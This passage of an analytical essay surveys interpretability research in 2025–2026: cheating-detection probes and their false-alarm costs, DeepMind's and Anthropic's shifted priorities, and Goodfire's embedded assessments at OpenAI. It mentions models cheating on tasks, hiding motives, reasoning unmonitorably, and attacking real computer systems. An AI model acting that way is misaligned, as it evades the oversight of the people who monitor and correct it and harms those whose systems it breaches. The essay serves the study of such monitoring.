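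Those passages discuss cheating but are not examples of it, so the probe's score may partly measure whether cheating is the topic. The probe might also wrongly flag a model that considers a shortcut and rejects it. Such false alarms would add up quickly at the scale where these monitors are most needed. Goodfire mentions an investigation at Anthropic that covered 481 million transcripts. If the probe flagged one honest transcript in a thousand, people would have about 480,000 of them to check.

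If the bank used a latent to find its fault, it could then check the text for colons directly, without even a probe, so the latent would be useful for only about a week.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It tries new methods only after those have failed.

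Much of the team's case rests on experience. They spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. They now think this taught them little, because nobody knew what a given amount of error meant for any practical use. They learned more from a few tasks with a clear result. They also point to obstacles that have persisted for years, including reconstruction error and networks that compensate when someone ablates a part.

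The decision to change direction also depends on premises that no experiment on sparse autoencoders could establish. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives enough weight to the possibility of very capable AI arriving in two to five years that it favours research that would be useful by then. It also judges that an additional researcher will achieve more in the new direction. Someone could accept every negative result and still think that full reverse-engineering deserves another decade of work. Nanda and colleagues agree that it should continue as one approach among several, but want to judge it by its results on tasks as well.

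In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that this way of thinking discourages important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The examples are less persuasive than they look, because we don't remember the many people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. But the first commenter has a point about tasks that stand in for a larger goal. A team that judged all its work by detection and steering would have had little reason to build the tools that traced Claude's replies in the wrong language to faulty translation pairs.

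Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind call sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but say that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset instead. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but took it as a reason to do more research on sparse autoencoders, while the DeepMind team took it as a reason to do less.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

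Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team previously aimed mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by splitting the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. Its new priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

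Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the need for these methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models from both companies have also attacked real computer systems. Anthropic has had to publicly explain why its models acted as they did, and the explanation often depends on what a model was representing when it acted.

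This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it isn't evidence that the available tools are good enough. Lindsey is fairly cautious about whether they are. Methods that translate activations into text have become useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Their caution fits the low success rate of natural language autoencoders in the hidden-motive audit.

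The two teams' agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent teams would be. They read each other's work, and DeepMind's leading example of practical success was an experiment by Lindsey's team. Both also belong to companies that sell AI models and need to find faults before the next release. Given the same evidence, a university group with no product to release could reasonably choose a question that takes longer to answer.

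### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire has gone in a different direction from the two larger laboratories. Its researchers still argue that networks are far more understandable than most of the field believes, and the company sells Silico, an interpretability-based product. In November 2026 it also began to examine OpenAI's models from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

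White-box tools depend on access more than any others, since an assessor without activations can only chat with the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but thinks the programme falls short of the promise.

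Money complicates Goodfire's position. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, backs the company, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI explored buying it. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work on neurons during the talks.

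An assessor has a reason to be lenient if it might have been bought by the company it assesses, or harsh if a competitor funds it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help with both problems. The price and the invitation show that OpenAI's leaders thought the methods might find faults, at a time when they badly needed an explanation, but are not evidence that the methods do find them.

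Anthropic has a commercial interest in white-box methods and has invested heavily in them, but its researchers helped to write the benchmark in which those methods did worse than varied prompting. They also released the models, the agent and the code, so Goodfire or anyone else who thinks the tools should have done better can rerun the audits with improved versions.
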